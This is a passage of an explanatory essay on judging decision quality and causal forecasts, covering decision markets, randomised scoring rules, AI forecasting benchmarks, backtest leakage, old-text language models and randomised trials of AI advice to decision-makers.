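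The correction requires knowing the hidden cause and how common it is. There may be several hidden causes, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI system could adjust for many at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. Adjusting for more variables can also make the estimate worse. If mobilising prevents war by persuading the rival to withdraw its troops, an analyst who compares only cases where the rival withdrew will miss the benefit.

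### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to compare their options. His slides *Conditional Markets* use the example of moving troops. One contract pays $1 if war breaks out after the government moves them, and buyers get their money back if it doesn't move them. A second contract works the same way for keeping the troops in place. If the first trades at 33 cents and the second at 12.5 cents, traders think war is more likely when the troops move. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

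In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that these prices are conditional forecasts and so carry the same confusion. Suppose people bet on the risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump orders the American military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would rightly consider the danger of Americans fighting Russians. But they would also infer that a president who gave that order was inclined to take other risks, and the price would reflect those risks too.

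A government could promise to follow the market prices, so that its choice revealed nothing about its mood. Dynomight offers a counterexample with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. People buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, and holders of the other contract get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B because if someone discovers before the close that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back.

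Bolton Bailey ran such a market, and revealed which kind of coin B was a day before the close. Until then traders had bid B far above A, although the final prices were right. Dynomight then described a version in which the prices can still be wrong when the organiser acts on them. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals what B is, so either is equally likely to come first. Before any reveal, the fair price U of coin B satisfies

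U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U), which gives U ≈ 0.74.

The final term is the refund buyers receive if B turns out to be tails. At 74 cents, B costs more than A, so the organiser flips the worse coin whenever the market closes before a reveal. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still have the higher price if its chance of heads were 45%, and flipping it would then lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

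In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the prices but before the decision. An organisation can avoid this by deciding as soon as it has measured the prices, and by letting people who know what the decision-maker knows trade beforehand. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can hold a market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

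This answer suits a company board that votes on a fixed date and has few secrets. It helps a president much less, because presidents often act on intelligence that traders don't have. Officials who traded on that intelligence would be leaking it, and a public market on bombing Cuba would have warned Khrushchev in the week before Kennedy announced the blockade. Changing the payment formula would not help either. Dynomight proves that no formula can always make people bid what they believe if the organiser cancels bets whenever the price ends up too low, because two traders may disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases, and those cases pay them both the same.

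### Choosing the worse-looking option on purpose

Scoring a single adviser can also reward her for misleading the decision-maker. Suppose a ministry asks an adviser about two job-training programmes and will run whichever she rates higher. She believes that programme A has a 5% chance of meeting its target and programme B a 60% chance. If she says so, the ministry runs B, and her expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she claims that B has no chance, the ministry runs A, and her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. She can therefore improve her score by steering the ministry towards a programme that she expects to fail.

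The computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues worked out a remedy. The ministry commits in advance to choosing at random, with a known chance for every option, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option it took. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that the probabilities can depend on the forecasts, provided that none is zero. The ministry could therefore take the higher-rated programme 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The honest adviser's expected score is then

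0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475 / 0.05) = 0.2875.

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the total she would get if the ministry ran both programmes and scored both forecasts.

| Expected score (lower is better) | Honest adviser | Adviser who says B has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry always takes the higher-rated programme | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Ministry chooses at random and weights the score | 0.2875 | 0.6475 |

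Lying now more than doubles her expected penalty. Random choice also solves the problem of the hidden cause, because a coming crisis can't influence the draw.

The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes run a programme that it expects to fail. It can do this less often, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make the rewards vary more and increase the worst-case loss for whoever pays them. At a 5% chance, a forecast about the lower-rated programme counts 20 times when the ministry runs it, and at 1% it counts 100 times. Over 20 decisions with a 5% chance each, there is also a 36% chance that the ministry never runs the lower-rated programme, in which case the dishonest adviser's forecasts about it are never scored.

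No government would let a random draw decide between war and peace in order to score its advisers fairly. Suppose that a blockade carried a 10% risk of nuclear war and an air strike 40%. If Kennedy had committed himself to a 1% chance of ordering the strike instead of the blockade, he would have added 0.3 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. He would also have had to order the strike if the draw selected it. If his advisers expected him to back down, they would treat the chance of a strike as zero, and the scoring would give them no reason to forecast its effects honestly.

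The method makes more sense when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which people bet on whether scientific findings will hold up in a repeat study. One simple rule is to give every study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the winnings by 20. A tax office choosing between two reminder letters could do the same. If the worse letter brings in 2% less money, sending it 5% of the time costs 0.1% of revenue.

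In *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise adopt. Occasionally skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Random rejection should give reliable forecasts of what happens without a change, but forecasts for adopted changes may still be biased.

### AI systems and conditional questions

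AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in 2025. Astral Codex Ten reported this about a year later, without figures, after talking to people at the institute. Those people said the systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. They expected gradual improvement, but thought current systems were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. The institute's 2025 ForecastBench update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, covers only ordinary yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show how large the gap is.

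Other evidence suggests that language models struggle to keep related probabilities consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. The models' probabilities allowed a guaranteed profit, which coherent probabilities never do. The problem was worse when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. Forecasts of an outcome under different options are also logically connected, because combined with the chance of each option being chosen, they imply an overall probability of that outcome.

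FutureSearch introduced what it calls decision forecasts in September 2026. A customer describes an outcome and some options, such as giving a charity nothing, $100 or $1,000. The company tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The forecaster should count every consequence of the choice, including how other people would react. FutureSearch says the forecasts are causal when four assumptions hold:

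- One particular person is deciding, not a committee.
- The decision-maker supplies the context.
- The decision will come soon.
- It will be hard to reverse.

Kennedy's decision fits this list surprisingly well, except that he could still bomb the sites after choosing a blockade. The context given to the forecaster probably matters most. If the forecaster knows everything the leader knows, as Hanson wants his traders to, the choice itself reveals nothing more about the world. But leaders may leave out a suspicion that influenced them, or a fact whose importance they missed.

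FutureSearch sells this product, and its evidence that the product is accurate comes from ordinary forecasts. It judges causal forecasts by reading the system's reasoning, which it says appears as good as a great human adviser's. It concedes that it has not fixed the example about pausing AI training. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) scores forecasts for every branch of a computer game by changing one thing in a saved game and playing on. Real decisions can't be replayed this way, so researchers can score only the forecasts for the option that was chosen.

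Grantmaking, which FutureSearch presents as a main use, would allow a better test. A foundation often has more good applications than money, so it could choose among the borderline ones by lottery and follow up both the funded and unfunded projects. If the system predicts that a grant will raise the average project's chance of success from 30% to 45%, about 160 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large.

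### Predicting the results of trials

Randomised trials already provide causal questions with known answers, because forecasters can predict a policy's average effect before they see the results.

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how 15 payments and psychological incentives would affect people's effort at a simple task. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives. A leader who only wants to pick the best option might do as well asking a group of non-experts. One who has to weigh an option's benefit against its cost has more reason to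 ask experts.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4, released in 2023, simulate how people would respond. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, so memorization alone can't explain the accuracy.

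A high correlation shows that the model's predictions were generally larger where the effects were larger, but not that they were the right size. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. If a programme costs $80 per person and brings a benefit of $50, a government relying on a forecast benefit of $100 would adopt it and lose money.

An adviser could build a record of 153 trial forecasts, the number needed to recognise a modest skill, in a few weeks. But survey experiments mostly measure what people say shortly after reading something, and the respondents have no reason to outwit the researcher. The risk of the blockade depended largely on how Khrushchev would respond to Kennedy, and an adviser could predict hundreds of survey results accurately without being any good at predicting a response like that.

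## Replaying decisions in simulated worlds and with models that do not know the outcome

Randomised trials can test an adviser's causal forecasts only where somebody has run a trial, and nobody has run one on naval blockades. In a simulated world, a researcher can return to the moment of a decision, change the decision and rerun events as often as necessary. Averaging the runs shows which option was better in expectation, and decision quality depends on that comparison. The drawback is that the world is invented. Another approach is to give a real decision to an AI system that doesn't know how it turned out.

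### The FOCUS programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to test the lessons people draw from past failures. A review might conclude, for example, that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had considered more hypotheses. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little research on how often such counterfactual claims are right.

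Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. The computer played the strategy game Civilization V against itself. Forecasters read a long report on one game, then estimated what would have happened if one thing had been different. In one game the Incas became by far the strongest power, and the forecasters had to say whether the Incas would still have done so if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers knew the average effect because they had rerun the game many times. Other questions concerned a pandemic, the spread of species and a variant of chess.

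Four teams competed. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes the five-stage method that the Charles River Analytics team used to generate and compare hypotheses.

| Team | Approach | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Screened volunteers from the public, using an eight-step process | 0.37 standard deviations better |
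| Charles River Analytics | Five-stage method | About the same |
| Control group | Students of intelligence analysis, with no extra training | |

Quartz published these scores before any research paper on the results had appeared. The scores suggest that people chosen for their accuracy about the real world can also do well in an invented one. They are weaker evidence about which methods work, because the teams differed in members as well as methods. Raytheon BBN wanted a process that anyone could use, but it selected its volunteers with intelligence and personality tests.

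In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), Raytheon BBN's researchers later compared ways of combining the forecasts of three-person teams. Including each member's earlier forecast along with the final one worked best. Giving more weight to people who were more accurate about the game's factual outcomes made the team's counterfactual forecasts slightly worse. That would be a reason not to choose advisers by their ordinary forecasting records, but the differences were tiny and may be due to chance.

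IARPA says the programme tested hundreds of people and improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores to support this. The final results for the whole programme do not appear to be public.

### A saved game with two futures

ForecastBench-Sim applies a similar idea to AI systems. Lee and colleagues use Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series, in which simple computer players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. The software saves a game at turn 60 and writes a report of about 300 lines, with maps. An AI system reads the report and answers questions about later turns, such as whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The game then continues, and the software scores the answers.

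The main test had 4,655 yes-or-no questions. The nine language models compared in detail had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The average score worsened from 0.205 on questions about turn 90 to 0.264 on questions about turn 270. The models could find facts in the report almost perfectly, so poor reading doesn't explain the errors.

The 4,655 questions came from only 11 games, and an unexpected war could affect dozens of answers at once. If answers about the same game had a correlation of 0.05, the full set would provide only as much information as roughly 210 independent questions.

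To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game and changed one thing, either switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. The models forecast the altered game twice, first without information about the change and then with it. The information improved the average score of each of the nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

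A model can improve in this way and still misestimate the effect. Suppose a change raises the chance of an event from 30% to 50%, and a model raises its forecast from 30% to 65%. Its expected Brier score improves by 0.0175, but it overestimates the effect by three-quarters.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much worse when told about the republic, with its Brier score rising from 0.169 to 0.360. Adding a meaningless condition barely changed the score. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself, not merely to the word "if". But if they scored it on the altered game, as their design requires, it would have done better by answering 50% every time, which gives a score of 0.25.

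ForecastBench-Sim so far plays each version of a game only once after the forecast, so luck can hide the effect of the change. In the example above, a single run of each version would show no difference half the time and an effect in the wrong direction 15% of the time. With 1,000 runs of each, the estimate would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true effect of 20. ForecastBench-Sim proposes multiple runs as future work.

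### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) also found, in *Is Capability a Liability?*, that more capable models can be worse at forecasting things that grow fast and then suddenly stop. They asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no forecast. More capable models were more accurate when forecasting the game 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.42, although its 95% interval ran from −0.72 to −0.02.

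The errors were mostly at the top of the range. The better models detected the growth, extended it further, and had larger errors when it stopped. To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced them. More capable models did worse on these (−0.62), but better on series that grew linearly before a similar fall (0.61).

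A yes-or-no score can miss this fault. Suppose two models each gave an 80% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and 500 people fall ill. Both get a Brier score of 0.64, even if the first gave a 10% chance of more than 10,000 cases and the second gave a 10% chance of more than 1,000,000. When the result falls below such a threshold, the usual penalty is a tenth of the gap between them, which is 950 for the first model and 99,950 for the second.

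The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. But the researchers chose these cases because the trend had broken, which can make even a skilful forecaster look bad.

Their measles data avoid this problem because they include every American season from 1928 to 1962 with enough records, 1,339 state-level outbreaks in total. The correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. But the models received only unlabelled numbers. In a smaller set of models, adding one sentence identifying the numbers as data on a communicable disease weakened the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

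Context did not always help. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told that the data showed inflation, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but still forecast that the trend would continue. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. An AI adviser could make the same mistake about an escalating military crisis that ends when one side backs down, as the Cuban missile crisis did in October 1962, but the study didn't test this.

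### From a game to a government

In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that Civilization V appealed to IARPA because, like real history, it is complex, depends on early events and involves chance. He calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who learn to reason well about simulated worlds will do better in the real one. Researchers could test this by training a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts on simulations, then asking the whole group to predict the results of real randomised trials.

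A model's score in a game does not show how accurately it would forecast real events. A Brier score of 0.22 in Freeciv depends on how predictable Freeciv is, and the game's computer players follow fixed rules. The ranking of models carries over only partly. Across 30 models, ranks in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with ranks on ForecastBench's questions based on real data.

A gap between ordinary and causal forecasts is more likely to transfer, because both kinds concern the same world and rules. If a model predicts a game well but often misjudges what a change of policy would do, a leader has reason to check its causal forecasts about a real rival more carefully. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured this gap well, since they describe their two interventions as demonstrations.

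A small gap in the game would be less reassuring, because the effect of a real decision can depend on how others interpret it. When Kennedy announced a blockade, part of its effect depended on what Khrushchev thought it revealed about Kennedy's intentions. The other civilizations in the game make no such inference when a researcher adds 500 gold to a treasury.

### Backtesting, and how the answer leaks in

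In backtesting, an evaluator asks an AI system to forecast a real event that has already happened as if it were still in the future. With thousands of past questions, the evaluator can build a long record within days, but only if the system doesn't know the answers. A model with no skill that remembered the answer to one question in four would improve its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19.

Some outcomes leak to the model through its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) divides a backtest score into skill, legitimate knowledge of recent events, and memorised outcomes. Recent knowledge is hard to separate from memorised outcomes because the training data includes more text about the period just before training ended. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from a set of past questions because the model showed signs of having learned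 the outcomes in training.

Search results can also reveal the outcome, even when they are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.24 when it saw only documents from before the forecast date, no better than without any documents. It scored 0.108 when it saw date-filtered documents that strongly gave away the outcome.

*ForecastGym* (2026) tested three commercial search services. The first gave no dates, the second let through the 61% of results that it couldn't date, and 12% of the third's results were dated after the cut-off. Using filtered results from the first two, Google's Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080, far better than any model or the betting market did with evidence collected before the outcome.

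The choice of questions can reveal the answers even if the documents do not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that has gone out of business. In 2024 someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in late 2025, but a person who writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to ask about it. A model could therefore do well by assuming that every company in the test survived. Case files compiled in hindsight contain the same kind of hints.

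The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. This excludes asking in 2026 whether a ruler will fall by 2030, because researchers might already be able to confirm that the ruler has fallen, but they could not yet confirm that the ruler will stay in power until then.

To stop searches from revealing the outcome, FutureSearch saves tens of thousands of web pages before each question resolves. Its latest set has 1,907 questions. A newer model may still have learned the outcome in training. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) adds a check for foreknowledge and a separate test on prediction markets that are still open, where nobody can know the outcome. Most famous decisions have neither a saved copy of the web nor an open market.

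### Models trained only on old text

For a historical decision, researchers could train a model only on text written before it was made. Several such models already exist, built partly to study the past and to test financial forecasts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one, TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists others.

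| Model | Text ends in | A later decision it should not know about |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | Going to war in July and August 1914 |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | The Berlin airlift of 1948 |
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | Invading Iraq in March 2003 (2002 version) |
| TiMaGPT | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | Locking down in March 2020 (2019 version) |

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and names several other models, including Talkie-1930 and GPT-1900. It points out that training a modern model further on old books does not give it a real knowledge cut-off, because the model still has its modern knowledge.

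None of the models in the table is suitable for replaying the missile crisis. The training data for Ranke-4B's latest version ends in 1946, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, while the data for ChronoGPT's earliest version includes decades of writing about how the crisis ended. An evaluator could give the 1946 model a briefing file, but the model would have to learn about the Cold War from that file.

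There is little evidence that these models reason well enough to advise anyone. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), far less text than leading models use. Luo and colleagues report that it performs reasonably well on language understanding, and they test its knowledge of 2,344 historical events and how well it keeps to its cut-off. These checks are useful, but a model could pass them and still give poor advice about a war.

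A weak model is also a poor test of foresight. Suppose a model trained only on text up to 1913 gave a general European war a 3% chance. The war may have been hard to foresee, or the model may have been too weak to predict it. Researchers could check the model's ability by training a modern model of the same size and comparing the two on reasoning problems that require no knowledge of later events.

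### The option that history did not take

Suppose somebody trains an excellent model on text ending in September 1962 and gives it Kennedy's papers, and the model recommends an air strike. An evaluator could compare its reasoning with the ExComm's and score its forecasts about the blockade, but could not learn from either what an air strike would have led to.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a related limit for AI systems that learn to predict the effects of actions. However much they learn from what happened, they cannot by themselves say what a different action would have led to under the same hidden conditions. The paper offers a partial solution for cases where the action and the hidden influence work as separate forces:

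result of the other option ≈ actual result + (predicted result of the other option − predicted result of the chosen option).

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 km north, but an unseen current also carries it 2 km east. If the model predicts that steering east would have taken the boat 10 km east, adding the 2 km drift gives a corrected estimate of 12 km. In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation in counterfactual results that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

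The correction works over short periods, but fails when the hidden influence changes how strongly an action affects the outcome or when outcomes jump suddenly. Both could have happened in Cuba, where a commander's willingness to exceed his orders might have turned an air strike into nuclear war.

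## Trials that give AI help to some decision-makers and not others

Researchers can measure the average effect of AI help by assigning it at random, as in the Wisconsin bail hearings. They give it to half of the decision-makers, or provide it for half of the decisions, and compare the two halves.

Random assignment matters because people tend to ask for help with hard decisions, so useful advice could look harmful if people chose when to get it. Similarly, in the earlier example, calling up reservists seemed to make war more likely because the government did it mostly when the rival was preparing to attack. If a coin toss decides who gets the advice, both groups face about the same mix of hard and easy decisions. On average, the toss also balances differences that nobody recorded.

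### What to settle before the trial

The organiser first has to choose whether to randomly assign AI help by person or by decision. Assigning it by decision gets more data from the same people, but their behaviour may change as they get used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this can bias the result. Suppose a leader is right 50% of the time before she starts using the AI. After a year of relying on it, she is right 60% of the time with its advice but only 45% without it, because she is out of practice. The trial would find a gain of 15 points, although her accuracy with advice is only 10 points higher than before she used the AI. If she had instead learned from the AI and reached 55% on her own, with her accuracy with advice still at 60%, the trial would find a gain of only 5 points.

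Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt with this problem. It can arise easily. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians read four case descriptions and received AI advice on three, with the unaided case chosen at random. If the unaided case was equally likely to come in any position, three-quarters of the unaided decisions were made by clinicians who had already seen AI advice on another case.

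Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each decision-maker a schedule for AI help. Some always get it, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the help with people who never had it shows how the AI affected the first group's unaided skill. The design needs many decision-makers, so it is poorly suited to studying a single head of government.

The organiser also has to decide what to compare the AI help with. Leaders already have staff, so a trial that compares AI advice with no extra advice may only show that a second opinion is useful. A fairer trial would give the other group an extra memo from their usual staff.

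Finally, the organiser has to name the measure before seeing any results, because measures can disagree, and choosing one afterwards could let the organiser call the same trial a success or a disappointment. In a large trial reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba gave some of its customer service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents worked faster and subjective service quality improved, but the assistant had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

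### A good assistant and a bad one

Forecasting is closer to strategic choice than customer service is, and forecasts can be scored against what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. The first used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

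The measure was the gap between each forecast and the true number, scaled so that the six questions were comparable. Lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Instructions to be biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

People with the biased assistant outperformed the control group by 28%, and people with the good one did so by 24%. The difference between the two assisted groups was not significant. When the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the good one was more accurate on every question. The biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471%.

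So the accuracy of the advice can't explain most of the gain. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. It may also be that many people didn't know the right order of magnitude and either assistant could supply it. The biased assistant's forecast of the number of commercial flights was 46% too high, but the people who used it had less than a tenth of the control group's average error on that question. Many people in the control group must have been wrong by far more than 46%. If this is the explanation, the gain would be much smaller for a foreign minister, who already knows the rough size of the quantities she deals with.

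The Bitcoin question asked about the computing power of the network, and some people seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin. When the researchers excluded that question, the good assistant significantly outperformed the biased one. They decided to make this comparison after seeing the data, so the result needs a repeat study. The effect of excluding one question also shows how little six questions can establish about which assistant is better, however many people answer them. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show that people forecast better with AI help than on their own.

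### Business plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used a strategy task, but compared AI plans with human plans instead of testing AI help. The researchers took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up programme, which had accepted five and rejected five. They gave the language model GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. Then 250 people with investment experience rated all ten businesses, seeing either the human or the AI version of each without knowing which it was.

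The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' own, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them. The whole advantage came from comparisons with plans the programme had rejected, and the AI versions did about as well as the plans it had accepted. The researchers had corrected the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so tidier writing doesn't explain the result. But choosing a problem worth solving is a large part of strategy, and the entrepreneurs had done that for the AI. Nobody ran the businesses, so the ratings are only evaluators' opinions of the plans.

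### Advice to real businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured how AI advice affected real businesses. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan firms, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms, and gave a random half of them a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The other half received a standard business guide. The owners then reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over two months.

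The average effect was close to zero. In one version of the analysis it was 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had planned to analyze firms above and below the median performance before the trial separately, and the effect differed between the two groups. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made weaker firms do nearly 10% worse and may have helped stronger firms do over 15% better. The gain is less certain because results vary more among successful firms.

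Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each, but they followed different suggestions. The weaker owners were more likely than similar owners without the adviser to cut prices or spend on advertising, steps that lose money unless they bring in enough customers. The stronger owners more often found something specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests the benefit depended on the owner's ability to pick good advice out of a long list.

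Grading only the adviser's answers would not have revealed this difference, since the answers were about equally good for both groups. Earlier trials on narrower tasks, such as writing business documents, had mostly found that weaker workers gained the most. Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the freedom owners in their trial had to choose which advice to follow. In a narrow task, nearly all the advice is useful or nearly all of it is harmful, so choosing well matters less.

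Like the owners in this trial, a head of government has to choose which advice to follow, so this trial is probably the best guide of those described here. But the owners' decisions were still very different from a decision about war, because the owners could try a lower price and undo it a week later, and they saw the effect on their takings almost at once.

### What makes a decision worse

Measuring firms' profits doesn't require knowing the best decision. But many experiments conclude that people decided badly with an AI system, for example because they trusted it too much. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that this conclusion makes sense only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed, 39 claimed to have found flaws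 in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in even one version of the experiment.

Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Suppose the researchers score each choice as follows.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | +0.8 |

If q is the probability of a delay, booking has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5q and not booking has −0.5 + 1.3q, so booking is better when q is below about 36%. A participant who doesn't know the scores might reasonably treat both mistakes as equally bad and book whenever a delay is less likely than not. At q = 40%, the researchers would count that as an error, perhaps as evidence of bias, even though booking is the right choice under the participant's assumption. The same problem arises if the researchers don't tell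 participants how often flights are delayed or what the AI's "confidence" refers to.

Researchers should tell participants the options, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is to begin with and how each choice will be scored. They should then compare participants' scores with the best score possible with that information. Hullman and colleagues also recommend asking participants for probabilities as well as choices. If someone correctly puts the chance of a delay at 40% but books when the scoring favours not booking, the mistake lies in the choice. If they put the chance at 10%, they started from the wrong probability, misread the AI's prediction or gave it the wrong weight.

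Strategic decisions can't fully meet this standard, because nobody knows the right starting probabilities and people disagree about how bad each outcome would be. A leader can supply part of what is missing by writing down a threshold in advance, for example that she would order an air strike only if the chance of war were below 5%. If she later puts the chance at 20% and orders the strike anyway, the decision is bad by her own threshold.

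### Accurate advice and fewer questions

AI advice can lower the quality of decisions even when it is accurate and people respond to it sensibly. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where a decision-maker receives advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. Gathering information takes effort, but the paper does not subtract that effort when it measures the quality of the final decision, since other people usually care about the decision and not about how hard it was to make.

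In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Not treating is always worth 0.

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and the tests take 0.244 in effort. If an AI system identifies every severe case correctly but can't distinguish the other two conditions, she treats the patients it flags at once. Each remaining patient has a one in three chance of having the mild condition, and further tests are no longer worth the effort, so she sends these patients home. Her decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before. She is better off because she saves the effort of testing, but patients with the mild condition no longer get treated.

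A leader might likewise stop asking questions if an AI system correctly told her that a rival was not preparing a full invasion. She might then fail to discover that the rival planned to seize a small island.

Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states of the world, whatever the options and their values. It can happen with three or more. Where harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it. The model assumes a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how reliable the advice is, and Chen and colleagues have not tested it on people. They recommend that evaluators record how much people test, search and verify after receiving AI advice, as well as what they decide.

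### A trial in one leader's office

The following design applies these lessons to a single leader. Three major decisions a year would take more than 13 years to reach 40, so the office would have to include lesser ones, such as whether to join a sanctions regime or replace an ambassador. For each decision:

1. An aide confirms that the decision is part of the trial and freezes the file. Emergencies are exempt, but nobody may exempt a decision after the draw.
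2. The leader writes down her preferred option and, for every option, her answers to five forecasting questions that will resolve within a few months.
3. The AI system does the same from the same file, without seeing her answers, and the aide seals its response.
4. A random draw selects 20 of the 40 decisions. In those, the leader reads the AI's response. In the others she reads an extra memo by her usual staff.
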